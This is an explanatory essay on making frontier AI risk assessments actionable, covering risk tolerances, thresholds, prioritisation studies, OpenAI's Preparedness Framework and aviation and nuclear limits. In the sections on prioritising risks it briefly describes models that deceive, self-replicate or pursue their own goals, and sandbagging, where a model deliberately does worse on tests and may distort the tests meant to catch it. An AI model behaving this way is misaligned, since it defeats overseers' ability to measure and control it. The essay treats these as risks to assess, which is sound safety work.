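# Actionable Risk Assessment for Advanced AI: Risk Tolerance, Thresholds and Proportionate Mitigation

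## What it means for a risk assessment to be actionable

A risk assessment of an advanced AI system is a structured attempt to work out what harm the system could cause, how severe it would be and how likely it is. "Advanced AI" covers large models that can write, program and reason across many subjects. Governments call these models frontier AI, dual-use foundation models or general-purpose AI. An assessment is actionable when its result settles, or at least narrows, the choice of what to do next, such as releasing the model, holding it back, adding a safeguard or running further tests.

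Many test reports are not actionable. Suppose a tester finds that a new model answers 71 of 100 hard questions about laboratory virology, 12 more than its predecessor. The figure may be accurate and the questions good, but nobody knows how to act on it unless the developer decided beforehand which scores would justify fewer restrictions and which would stop the release. Without that decision, the developer will probably go ahead as planned, and it can call almost any score reassuring. Now suppose that before the test the developer had written down three responses. Below 50, it changes nothing. From 50 to 80, it adds filters for biological questions and runs a trial with human novices. Above 80, it keeps the model inside the company until stronger protections are ready. These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to justify, but every possible score now has a planned response, even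 if that response is to do nothing.

The French National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) reached similar advice starting from the problem of limited budgets. As the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarised it in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), evaluators should first be clear about which decision their work will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step. They can then begin with light tests and go deeper only where a signal appears.

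### The Joint Statement of November 2024

On 20 November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, called for actionable assessments in its *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*. "Actionable" is the first of the statement's six headings, and the five-sentence paragraph under it describes most of a method for making such assessments.

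Its main recommendation, given in the opening sentence, is that assessors should work in a way that can directly inform mitigation, meaning measures that lower the likelihood or severity of harm. The Network wanted mitigation to be both "proportionate and effective". A total ban on chemistry questions might be effective but far out of proportion, while a warning label might be easy to add but useless. The Network suggested, for example, that assessors estimate risk against specified evaluation criteria, such as tolerance levels or thresholds.

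Assessors may concentrate on prioritised risk domains, which are classes of harm they assess as a unit, such as biological weapons or cyberattack. They should define these domains with input from a range of stakeholders, including subject experts, and can rank them by severity, likelihood, or societal resilience, which is how well society can prevent, absorb and recover from the harm. Decision-makers can define in advance their risk tolerance, the level of risk they will accept, so that a given level of identified risk translates into a particular set of mitigations. To illustrate how the criteria and the tolerance connect, assessors can use example scenarios in which the tolerance "would be met", though this phrase could mean either that the risk has stayed within the limit or that it has reached it.

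The Network used "should" twice, for the general aim and for consulting stakeholders about domains. It used "may" or "can" for everything else: prioritising domains, setting a tolerance in advance and writing scenarios. The members also kept the freedom to conduct, apply and adapt any risk assessment or risk-benefit trade-off in line with international and domestic frameworks. A government could therefore skip both the tolerance and the scenarios and still act consistently with the text.

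This caution is understandable, because ten members with different legal systems had to agree, and they acknowledged that the science and practice of assessment were still changing. But the optional parts matter a good deal to whether an assessment is actionable. An assessor can judge whether mitigation is "proportionate" only against some standard, and without a stated tolerance the assessor has to find another one. The assessor could compare the new product with similar products already in use, but this can show only that the new product is no worse than an old one, which may itself have been too dangerous. An assessment can therefore be actionable without a tolerance set in advance, but it is hard to see how an assessor could defend a particular level of mitigation without a standard that serves the same purpose.

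Under the other five headings the Network called for assessments that are transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible.

### From Seoul to the renamed Network

Much of this thinking came from voluntary commitments that the UK government announced at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies had accepted them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai. The full text is in the document archive AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company undertook to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. It would check whether a model had crossed a threshold and monitor how close it was. It would also explain how it had chosen its thresholds and give specific examples of situations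 in which a model would pose intolerable risk. Each company would describe beforehand what it would do on reaching a threshold, and would continue only if it judged that the risk remaining after mitigation would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation could achieve that, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

Tolerance, examples and a planned response all appear there, six months before the Joint Statement and in firmer language. The companies wrote "will" where the institutes later wrote "can". But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and may define them by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. The only general requirement is that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. This usefully rules out a limit such as "dangerous levels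 of skill" if nobody has said how to measure it. The UK government's page of the same title (2024) records organisations that joined later, up to February 2025.

At the same summit in Seoul, 27 nations also agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, including agreement on when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without mitigation, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the Network to an announcement in Seoul by Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, and to a founding document called the Seoul Statement of Intent. The Network's members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first met in San Francisco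 on 21 November 2024, one day after the date on the Joint Statement, and adopted the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024).

A year later, the emphasis had shifted towards measurement. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The news service MLex highlighted the removal of "safety" in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

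The documents that followed reflect the new emphasis. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) reports that members agreed evaluators must specify what they are evaluating for before they begin. It lists as an open question whether evaluators should use risk models, meaning theories of how the thing they measure could lead to real-world harm. Some outside evaluators already use them, but participants pointed out that tests, such as public benchmarks, do not always measure risk. In July 2026 the Network, under its new acronym NAAIMES, published its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide advises outside testers to decide the purpose of a test first, because it shapes every later choice, and then to define precisely what they are measuring. Interpreting the results is "not in scope", and neither are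 tests of safeguards or studies of how much a model helps a human user carry out a task.

The guide covers automated tests because new testers will probably run those first, and the Network may turn to the other subjects later, so it would be unfair to call the guide a retreat from the Joint Statement. But the Network still has not published equally detailed guidance on how to get from a result to a response, the step that makes an assessment actionable, even though it recommended that step.

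### The basic terms

The vocabulary for that step comes largely from the safety of ordinary products. ISO and IEC, two international federations that write technical standards, define most of it in *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51. A portable electric heater can illustrate how the terms fit together.

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, here the red-hot heating element. *Severity* is how bad the harm would be, from a burn that needs first aid to a fatal house fire. *Likelihood* is how probable the harm is in a stated period. Guide 51 breaks likelihood into three parts: how often people or property are exposed to the hazard, how often a hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the heater, these might be how many hours it runs, how often it tips over, and whether somebody is in the room to pick it up. *Risk* is the combination of severity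 and likelihood.

Suppose that each year one heater in 100 tips over while it is on, and one such fall in 1,000 starts a serious fire. Multiplying the two gives 10 fires per million heaters a year, which is the *inherent risk*, the risk before any mitigation. The maker then fits a switch that cuts the power when the heater tips, and tests show that it works in 95 falls out of 100. The remaining five per cent of falls cause 0.5 fires per million heaters a year, which is the *residual risk*.

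Whether 0.5 is good enough depends on how much risk the maker decides to tolerate, which a test cannot determine. Suppose the maker will tolerate one serious fire per million heaters a year. That limit is a *risk threshold*, since it states a likelihood and a severity directly. *Evaluation*, as ISO and IEC use the word, means comparing the estimated risk with the limit. An estimate of 10 is too high, and 0.5 is tolerable. AI testers generally use "evaluation" for the test itself, which causes some confusion. In the older ISO and IEC vocabulary, the test is part of the analysis and evaluation comes after it. The Network's guide of July 2026 stops before evaluation in this sense.

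The maker can also turn the risk threshold into a test that a laboratory can run. To bring 10 fires down to one, the switch has to work in at least 90 falls out of 100, so that can be the pass mark. AI developers do something similar with a *capability threshold*, a limit defined by what a model can do and used as a proxy for risk. Such a proxy can go wrong. If families with small children buy most of the heaters and twice as many tip over, the inherent risk doubles to 20 fires per million, and the switch must now work 95 times in 100. A switch that works 92 times would still pass the old test, but the heaters would cause 1.6 fires per million a year, well over the limit of one.

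Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Every product has some residual risk, and a product is safe when somebody has examined that risk and accepted it.

### The standard sequence

The order in which to do all this is also well established. ISO 31000, the general risk management standard that ISO (2018) publishes for organisations of every kind, and Guide 51 agree on the main steps:

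1. Set the scope and the criteria, including how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it.
2. Identify the hazards and the ways in which they could lead to harm, including misuse that one can reasonably foresee.
3. Analyse each risk, estimating its severity and likelihood and noting how uncertain the estimates are.
4. Evaluate, by comparing the estimates with the criteria.
5. Mitigate where the risk is too high.
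6. Reassess what remains, and repeat until the risk is tolerable.

Organisations set the criteria first, although ISO adds that they should keep reviewing them and amend them if necessary. The evaluation step supports a decision, and ISO lists five possible ones: do nothing further, consider ways of treating the risk, analyse it further, maintain the existing controls, or reconsider the objectives. Further analysis is a legitimate outcome, but it is also the easiest one to keep choosing indefinitely, so an assessor who wants an actionable result needs to know what that analysis would have to show.

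To reduce risk, Guide 51 puts design changes first, then guards and protective devices, then instructions to the user, because guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. Reassessment matters partly because a measure can create new risks, as when the new switch in the heater short-circuits. The Network applies the same logic to AI under its "iterative" heading, which covers assessing risks at regular intervals, before and after release, and feeding monitoring results back into the assessment.

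The two standards differ on whose risk counts. Under ISO 31000, an organisation manages risk to its own objectives, and its criteria should reflect its own values, objectives and resources. Under Guide 51, tolerable risk depends on the current values of society. The two approaches may lead to similar decisions for a heater maker. They clearly differ for a company whose model could contribute to an epidemic, since most of the people who would be harmed have no part in the company's objectives. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes the overall sequence from ISO 31000 but gives Guide 51 priority on content. It also prefers "mitigation" to ISO's broader word "treatment", which includes sharing a risk through insurance or simply retaining it, neither of which makes the harm itself less likely or less severe.

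Neither standard gives anyone much power over a developer. ISO 31000 is guidance, and ISO's catalogue entry *Risk management* (2018) states that organisations cannot use the standard for certification. ISO confirmed the standard in 2023 and has since marked it for revision.

The sequence also fits frontier AI less well than it fits heaters. A heater has one intended use, while a general-purpose model has thousands. Other companies also build the model into their own products, and its abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Ziosi and colleagues found that frontier developers mostly express their criteria as capability thresholds, whereas older safety-critical industries state how much harm they will accept and how often. When a developer sets such a threshold without linking it to a concrete account of how harm would come about, they argue, its mitigations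 become harder to justify and calibrate.

An actionable assessment of an AI model has to supply that record, which it can do as a chain. The assessor chooses a risk *domain*, and a decision-maker states a *tolerance* for harm in it. A *threshold* turns the tolerance into something testers can check. A *scenario*, a step-by-step account of how the model's capability could lead to the harm, justifies where the threshold is set. Tests and other *evidence* show which side of the threshold the model falls on, and with how much confidence. The *safeguard* is the response the developer had already chosen for that result. If the scenario is wrong, a model can pass every test and still exceed the tolerance, as the heater with the 92 per cent switch did.

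## Choosing which risks to assess first

People have described far more AI risks than anyone can assess carefully. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue drawn from 74 earlier lists, contains 1,725 risks. An institute that can complete only three thorough studies a year needs some reason to choose whether to study biological weapons or fraud first.

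The International Network of AI Safety Institutes suggested three criteria for ranking risk domains: severity, likelihood and societal resilience. It introduced them with the word "including", so assessors may add others. It did not explain how to combine the criteria, although the choice of method can reverse the ranking.

### Three rankings of the same risks

The table compares three risks from an imaginary new model, using invented figures. Expected harm is the chance of the event in a year multiplied by the typical loss. The last column shows how much of that expected harm remains after society's defences have acted.

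| Risk | Chance in a year | Typical loss | Expected harm | Worst case | Share society prevents or absorbs | Expected harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware against small firms | 90% | $1 billion | $900 million | $10 billion | 70% | $270 million |
| Fraud with cloned voices | 100% | $600 million | $600 million | $3 billion | 20% | $480 million |
| Engineered disease outbreak | 0.1% | $400 billion | $400 million | $2 trillion | 25% | $300 million |

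Ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) ranks first by expected harm, and the outbreak ranks last. The outbreak ranks first by worst case, with 200 times the harm of the next risk. Voice fraud ranks first by the harm that remains after society's defences have acted, and ransomware ranks last, because in this example most firms can restore their files from backups while few fraud victims recover their money.

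Expected harm is the conventional measure for ranking risks. Saeri and colleagues read ISO 31000 as advising organisations to rank by it and allocate mitigation in proportion. But the ranking can depend on a very small probability that nobody knows well. If the chance of an outbreak is 1 in 400 rather than 1 in 1,000, its expected harm rises to $1 billion and it comes first in all three rankings. No test of a model could distinguish those two probabilities. Ranking by worst case avoids this problem but ignores likelihood, so a very unlikely disaster can rank above a common and costly one.

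Resilience is the least familiar of the three criteria and probably the hardest to estimate. It varies by country, since a place with good hospitals and well-drilled banks can absorb more harm. It can also fail as attacks increase. Backups and repair crews that cope with 100 ransomware attacks a month may not cope with 10,000, and a model that makes attacks cheaper could cause that increase. An assessor who treats the table's 70 per cent as fixed would then underrate the risk. Still, considering resilience helps show, as severity and likelihood do not, when strengthening weak defences may do more good than restricting the model.

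The Network also asked for assessments to be "comprehensive", meaning that assessors should connect them to a broad range of potential and existing harms and consider the effects of large-scale AI adoption. This is in some tension with concentrating on a few priorities. Assessors could satisfy both requests by looking briefly at many risks and then studying a few thoroughly, provided that the brief look can change which risks they prioritize.

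### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues made the largest attempt to rank AI risks against one another. They ran a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and held rounds in September, October and November 2025. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts.

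The panel rated the 24 groups into which the MIT repository sorts its risks. Each expert rated severity only for subjects he or she claimed to know, so between 34 and 163 people covered each risk. They spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of at least $100 billion or the worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would carry on as before, and then assuming that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. These are the five risks with the highest mean severity in the first scenario, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

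| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

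"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, weapons design or self-replication, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or a model pursuing its own goals. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI in attacks. The researchers acknowledge that the two categories overlap, since a model that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs in both.

Without new mitigation, the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigation, its estimate stayed above 10 per cent for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. Mitigation also changed the order of the risks. Competitive dynamics, in which developers race to stay ahead by releasing unsafe systems, fell from about 17 to 7 per cent, well below environmental harm at 12. The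 researchers could not tell whether some risks fell most because mitigation works better on them or because their estimates started higher.

The order within the top five means very little, because only 0.05 points separate the first from the last. The experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe was, especially for risks with no history to learn from, such as misalignment. All 272 could also name up to three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, named by only 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralisation at 23.5 per cent. Overreliance on AI came eighth in this vote but only twentieth by severity.

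There are good reasons to distrust the absolute figures. The panellists were specialists in AI risk, not proven forecasters, and earlier research found that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Some panellists had volunteered, and volunteers for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, though for far larger catastrophes, with about 800 million deaths. Even with mitigation, the panel gave all 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, including toxic content, although one panellist wrote that a catastrophe from toxic content alone was unlikely within five years. This shared minimum may partly reflect how people fill in percentages. Saeri and colleagues present the figures as a summary of beliefs, not as calibrated frequencies.

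So the study can help an institute sort risks into rough tiers, but it cannot justify assessing the second-ranked risk before the third. It also does not cover which mitigations would work or what they would cost. And some of its top risks are not properties of a model. A developer can test whether its model writes malware, but not for competitive dynamics, which depend on what rival companies do.

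### OpenAI's five criteria and the official lists

Developers have mostly chosen their domains by a different method. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for severe risks, has a short list of "tracked categories". For each of these OpenAI measures what its models can do and prepares safeguards in advance. A capability qualifies only if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

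1. *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: it can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe*: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. *Net new*: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021 and no frontier AI.
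5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

These criteria filter risks, whereas the Network's criteria rank them. Of the risks in the invented table, only the outbreak could pass, because even the worst cases of ransomware and voice fraud fall far below the severity threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's method is therefore close to ranking by worst case. Likelihood hardly matters at this stage beyond the need for a plausible path, although OpenAI considers it later when choosing safeguards. Resilience counts only under the fifth criterion, which is about whether anyone could repair the damage.

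In April 2025, three categories met OpenAI's criteria for tracking: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability of AI to speed up AI research). (Attacks on small firms would receive some attention anyway, because the tests for larger cyberattacks measure many of the same skills.) OpenAI placed five more in a second tier of "research categories", which it studies but does not yet track: long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, sandbagging (deliberately doing worse in tests), undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

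The list may change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its model Astra neared a critical threshold for cyber capabilities. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, much of the framework dated from 2023, and OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out in it.

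The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) names four risks that every developer that signs it must assess, even if the developer's own criteria would not have selected them. Developers sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Risk domain | OpenAI, April 2025 | EU Code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Required |
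| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research | Required |
| Cyberattack | Tracked | Required |
| Loss of control | Self-improvement tracked; autonomy, replication and related abilities in research | Required |
| Harmful manipulation | Outside the framework | Required |

The four risks are a minimum, because signatories must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, published a taxonomy similar to OpenAI's in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It centres on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, and autonomous behaviour by advanced models.

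Weapons and cyberattack appear on every list and near the top of the Delphi ranking, so an institute can assess them first without much argument. The lists differ most over manipulation.

### The case of persuasion

OpenAI also tracked persuasion until April 2025, when it dropped the category. It argued that many problems with persuasive AI need solutions at the level of society or of whole systems. It also said that its framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

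OpenAI continued to forbid the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, to investigate influence operations and to study how persuasive its models are. It also worked on standards that record where content came from, and supported state legislation on the subject in Florida and California. This division of labour is reasonable if a developer could hardly remove a model's persuasive skill without damaging its ability to write well. Labels on synthetic video, by contrast, could help against every model on the market.

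OpenAI did not explain which of the five criteria persuasion failed, but one can check them. A causal path is easy to imagine, such as a campaign that holds millions of personalised conversations before a close election. Persuasion can also be measured. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), from AISI and the University of Oxford, reported in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The comparison with experts also bears on the "net new" criterion because, although propaganda is old, no campaign in 2021 could give every voter a private conversation with someone more persuasive than a debate champion.

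The remaining criteria are severity and timing. Persuasion probably fails mainly on severity, because OpenAI defines severe harm by deaths, injuries and dollars. A manipulated election need not kill anyone, and its economic cost may be impossible to establish, so it might not count as severe. Persuasion might also fail on timing, because its effects could build up over months, although an election is hard to undo once the winner has taken office.

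Critics can reasonably object that this is a choice of definition and not a finding about persuasion. When the scale of harm included damage to democracy, the Delphi panel placed false information among its five most severe risks, and 22.1 per cent of the experts named disinformation and influence as a top concern. Critics can also make the practical objection that a rule against political campaigning binds customers rather than the developer. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold in a tracked category until it has sufficient safeguards, but no level of persuasive skill now triggers that restriction.

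The preprint does not settle the dispute. Persuading people to donate in an experiment is very different from manipulating an election, and a real campaign would also have to draw people into conversation and compete with opponents using similar tools. But the preprint weakens any argument that persuasion is too vague to test or is not a new risk. The EU's decision to require an assessment looks better supported than it did in 2025, although the right response to a high score remains unclear.

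### Whether a risk should have to be measurable

The argument for OpenAI's second criterion also applies to the thresholds in the Seoul commitments, because a limit cannot trigger a response if nobody can check whether it has been crossed. A category without a usable test may even do harm, because the developer can report that it "monitors" the risk while learning nothing, and the work takes specialists away from other research.

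A risk is often measurable only because someone has already funded tests for it. Multiple-choice questions about virology are cheap to write and score, but a study of how a model changes public trust over five years is expensive. If measurability decides which risks receive attention, the well-studied ones will be studied even more, and the others will remain unmeasurable because too little work has been done on them.

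OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to its research tier partly because the know-how is classified, so nobody can study it fully outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers such as access to fissile material, which make the harm less likely and are a fair reason for a lower priority. But secrecy only makes the risk harder for OpenAI to assess, not smaller, and a government laboratory with the necessary clearances could conclude that the risk is measurable.

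Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse in tests, is a further problem because it would make other dangers, including those that OpenAI tracks, look smaller than they are. It is also hard to measure, because the model could distort the tests for sandbagging too.

It would be better to use the criterion to decide what kind of work each risk needs next. A severe risk with good tests needs a threshold, while an equally severe risk without them needs research funding and perhaps some precaution in the meantime. OpenAI's second tier partly does this. The company has committed to developing threat models and tests for the categories in that tier and, where feasible, publishing summaries. In a few cases it requires more. For example, the research category for long-range autonomy calls for a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model reaches a High or Critical level in a tracked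 category. But the tier has no deadlines, so a risk could stay in it indefinitely.

### Rights and gradual harms

Severity and likelihood are suitable measures of risk for events such as explosions, epidemics and power cuts, but many people doubt that they suit discrimination, loss of privacy or a slow decline of trust in what people read.

Such harms can be put on a scale. The one by Saeri and colleagues covers ten areas of harm, including human rights, democratic norms, privacy and unequal treatment. For privacy, a breach affecting up to 1,000 identifiable people is minor, one affecting up to a million is substantial, and a total surveillance state is catastrophic. For democracy, the levels range from slight irregularities through systematic voter suppression to worldwide collapse. Leaving these harms out because they are difficult to count would in effect value them at zero, which is harder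 to defend than a rough estimate.

The method works best when a harm comes from many separate decisions. If a bank uses a model to screen loan applications, an assessor can count how many qualified applicants out of 10,000 the model wrongly rejects and compare the rate between groups. The assessor can use this rate to estimate the likelihood of harm, and the consequences of being denied a loan to judge its severity.

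Ranking risks works less well when assessors compare different kinds of harm. The researchers concede that their levels may not match across areas. Permanent authoritarian rule, for example, might be as bad as 100 million deaths, yet it shares the top level with just over a million deaths. Experts may also have thought mainly about money because it is easy to count, and may have found a sudden attack easier to picture than a gradual social change. All of this could lower gradual harms in the ranking for reasons unrelated to their importance.

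Gradual harms also lack a clear baseline. One panellist gave the example of a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and die waiting. An assessor could count all those deaths, or only the difference from the most likely alternative, which might be a blood test that the same patients cannot afford. The baseline for an explosion is usually no explosion, but when a technology replaces an already unfair system, the choice of baseline may determine whether there is any added harm to rank.

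The deeper objection to ranking risks by expected harm is moral. Expected harm is a sum, so a large benefit to many people can outweigh a serious wrong to a few, and rights usually exist to forbid that exchange. A court would not excuse a bank for rejecting applicants by race just because the total damage was small. This seems to me the strongest reason to treat some rights as fixed requirements that a system must meet wherever it ranks. Severity and likelihood can still help decide which possible violations to investigate first. For slow changes with no single victim or event, such as declining trust, repeated surveys after release are likely to be more informative than one probability estimate made beforehand.

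### Who is consulted, and what it changes

The Network wanted the process to involve subject experts, the private sector, civil society, academia and government, as well as people whom the risks may directly affect. It also wanted social scientists to work with engineers.

In practice, consultation is narrower. When OpenAI decides which capabilities to track, it uses its own research and, "where appropriate", comments from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government and its partners. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews and approves the threat models. OpenAI does not mention civil society groups or members of the public at this stage. The Delphi panel was broader but still made up of experts. Of those who gave an affiliation, 69 per cent worked at universities or other research organisations, 5 per cent in government and 4 per cent at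 frontier AI companies. About 79 per cent of those who gave a region came from North America or Europe. The panel judged users and other affected people to be the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but the team did not recruit anyone for belonging to those groups.

Wider consultation matters more for deciding what counts as harm and who suffers it than for estimating how much a model helps a trained virologist, where it would be of little use. One panellist complained that the survey had no proper place for a person who is refused a loan. If the AI system is biased, the bank using it may lose some money, but the applicant may lose the chance to buy a home. The survey had a general category for affected people, but an assessor who had talked to rejected applicants would probably have started with those applicants.

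Consultation can change the boundaries between severity levels. Saeri and colleagues first set the lower bound for a catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion, but six experts who tested the survey thought this was too low compared with the other levels. Some risks already cost more than that every year. The team raised the bound to $100 billion, which left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level. The change makes sense if the top level is for unprecedented disasters. Victims of fraud might have argued for keeping the lower figure, since losses above it were already happening.

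## Risk tolerance and the case for fixing it in advance

Once an institute has chosen which risks to assess, somebody has to set a risk tolerance for each of them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk tolerance as a well-characterised level of acceptable risk that nobody should exceed, and proposes that each developer commit to staying below it.

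Risk appetite, unlike risk tolerance, usually means how much risk a company wants to take for its own purposes, such as the chance of a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that some business standards also use the phrase for a limit. A company might be willing to risk a billion dollars on a product that could fail, yet tolerate almost no risk to the lives of strangers, who, unlike its shareholders, did not choose to bear the risk.

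Risk acceptance criteria include any condition under which an organisation will accept a risk, and a risk tolerance is only one of them. An organisation could instead accept a risk because it uses the best available technology, or because the people affected have consented. A surgeon relies on consent when operating on a patient who may die, and a fixed limit on deaths would not serve as well. Koessler and colleagues point out that the choice between such criteria reflects an ethical view, which organisations rarely state. Numerical limits are based mostly on general welfare, but regulators can adjust them to protect particular people. US oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

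A tolerable risk is also not quite the same as an acceptable one. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) distinguished the two after a public inquiry into a nuclear power station. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) defines tolerating a risk as living with it for the sake of some benefit, trusting that somebody controls it properly and will keep reducing it where possible. Accepting a risk means taking it more or less as it is.

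The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to say at what point severe risks become intolerable, which is the upper limit of what HSE calls tolerable risk. The commitments do not mention a lower level at which a company may stop trying to reduce the risk. A company could therefore meet the commitments by staying just under its own limit.

### What a tolerance has to specify

The statement "We do not tolerate serious cyber risk" rules out nothing in particular. To turn it into a limit, a developer has to specify a harm, a severity, a likelihood, a period and a unit (the thing the limit applies to). For a model that could help criminals attack small firms with ransomware, a hypothetical tolerance might be: in any 12 months, the chance that criminals using this model cause small firms more than $500 million in extra losses must stay below 1 in 100.

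Each part changes what the limit allows. The harm is money lost by small firms, so a ransomware attack that shuts a hospital and kills patients needs a separate limit. The severity is $500 million, and without it a single stolen laptop would count as much as a national crisis. "Extra" means losses that would not have happened without the model, so measuring them requires a baseline. Koessler and colleagues add that the limit should say where the harm may occur. In the US nuclear industry, the limit for individuals covers people within one mile of a plant, and the limit for society covers those within 50 miles. A developer that sells its model worldwide has no such natural boundary.

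The period a risk limit covers can exclude a risk by accident. A 12-month limit fits the business year, but a group building a biological weapon might need several years, so an assessor who looks only at the next 12 months could miss the attack. A limit for a shorter period also has to be lower, because it covers less of the total risk.

The unit is the easiest part for developers to overlook. Campos and colleagues offer as an example a limit of 10 per cent a year on the chance that a large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, helps somebody to damage critical infrastructure. This limit includes a harm, a likelihood and a period, and the authors deliberately describe the severity in words because it is hard to quantify. But the limit could apply to one model or to all models on the market together. If it applies to each model separately, ten models that just meet it would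 together have a 65 per cent chance of enabling such damage within a year, assuming their risks are independent.

### How aviation and nuclear regulators set limits

The best-known numerical limit comes from US aviation. According to FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular from the Federal Aviation Administration that replaced one from 1988, a catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight-hour. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft that results from one or more faults, such as the loss of all flight controls. The limits tighten as the effects get worse:

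| Failure condition | Effect on people aboard | Highest average probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

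The figure of one in a billion applies to each catastrophic failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the objective for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident per 10 million hours. If a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each can account for only a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours. Campos and colleagues convert this figure into one catastrophic event per 114,155 years of flying and treat it as the acceptable frequency of accidents. But an aircraft with 100 such conditions could meet each limit and still have a catastrophic failure about once in 1,140 years of flying.

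British nuclear regulation starts from the risk to the individual. HSE looked at the risks people already ran and found that 1 in 1,000 a year was about the highest risk of death that any large group of workers ordinarily accepted. It reasoned that a member of the public, who has not chosen the risk and earns no wage from it, should face at most a tenth of that. The limit for any large industrial plant was therefore 1 in 10,000 a year, close to the average risk of dying in a traffic accident at the time. At the low end, HSE thought that a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 a year, similar to that of electrocution at home, does not make people change their behaviour. The same concept is central to the decisions of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates the industry, and Koessler and colleagues found both figures in its 2020 guidance.

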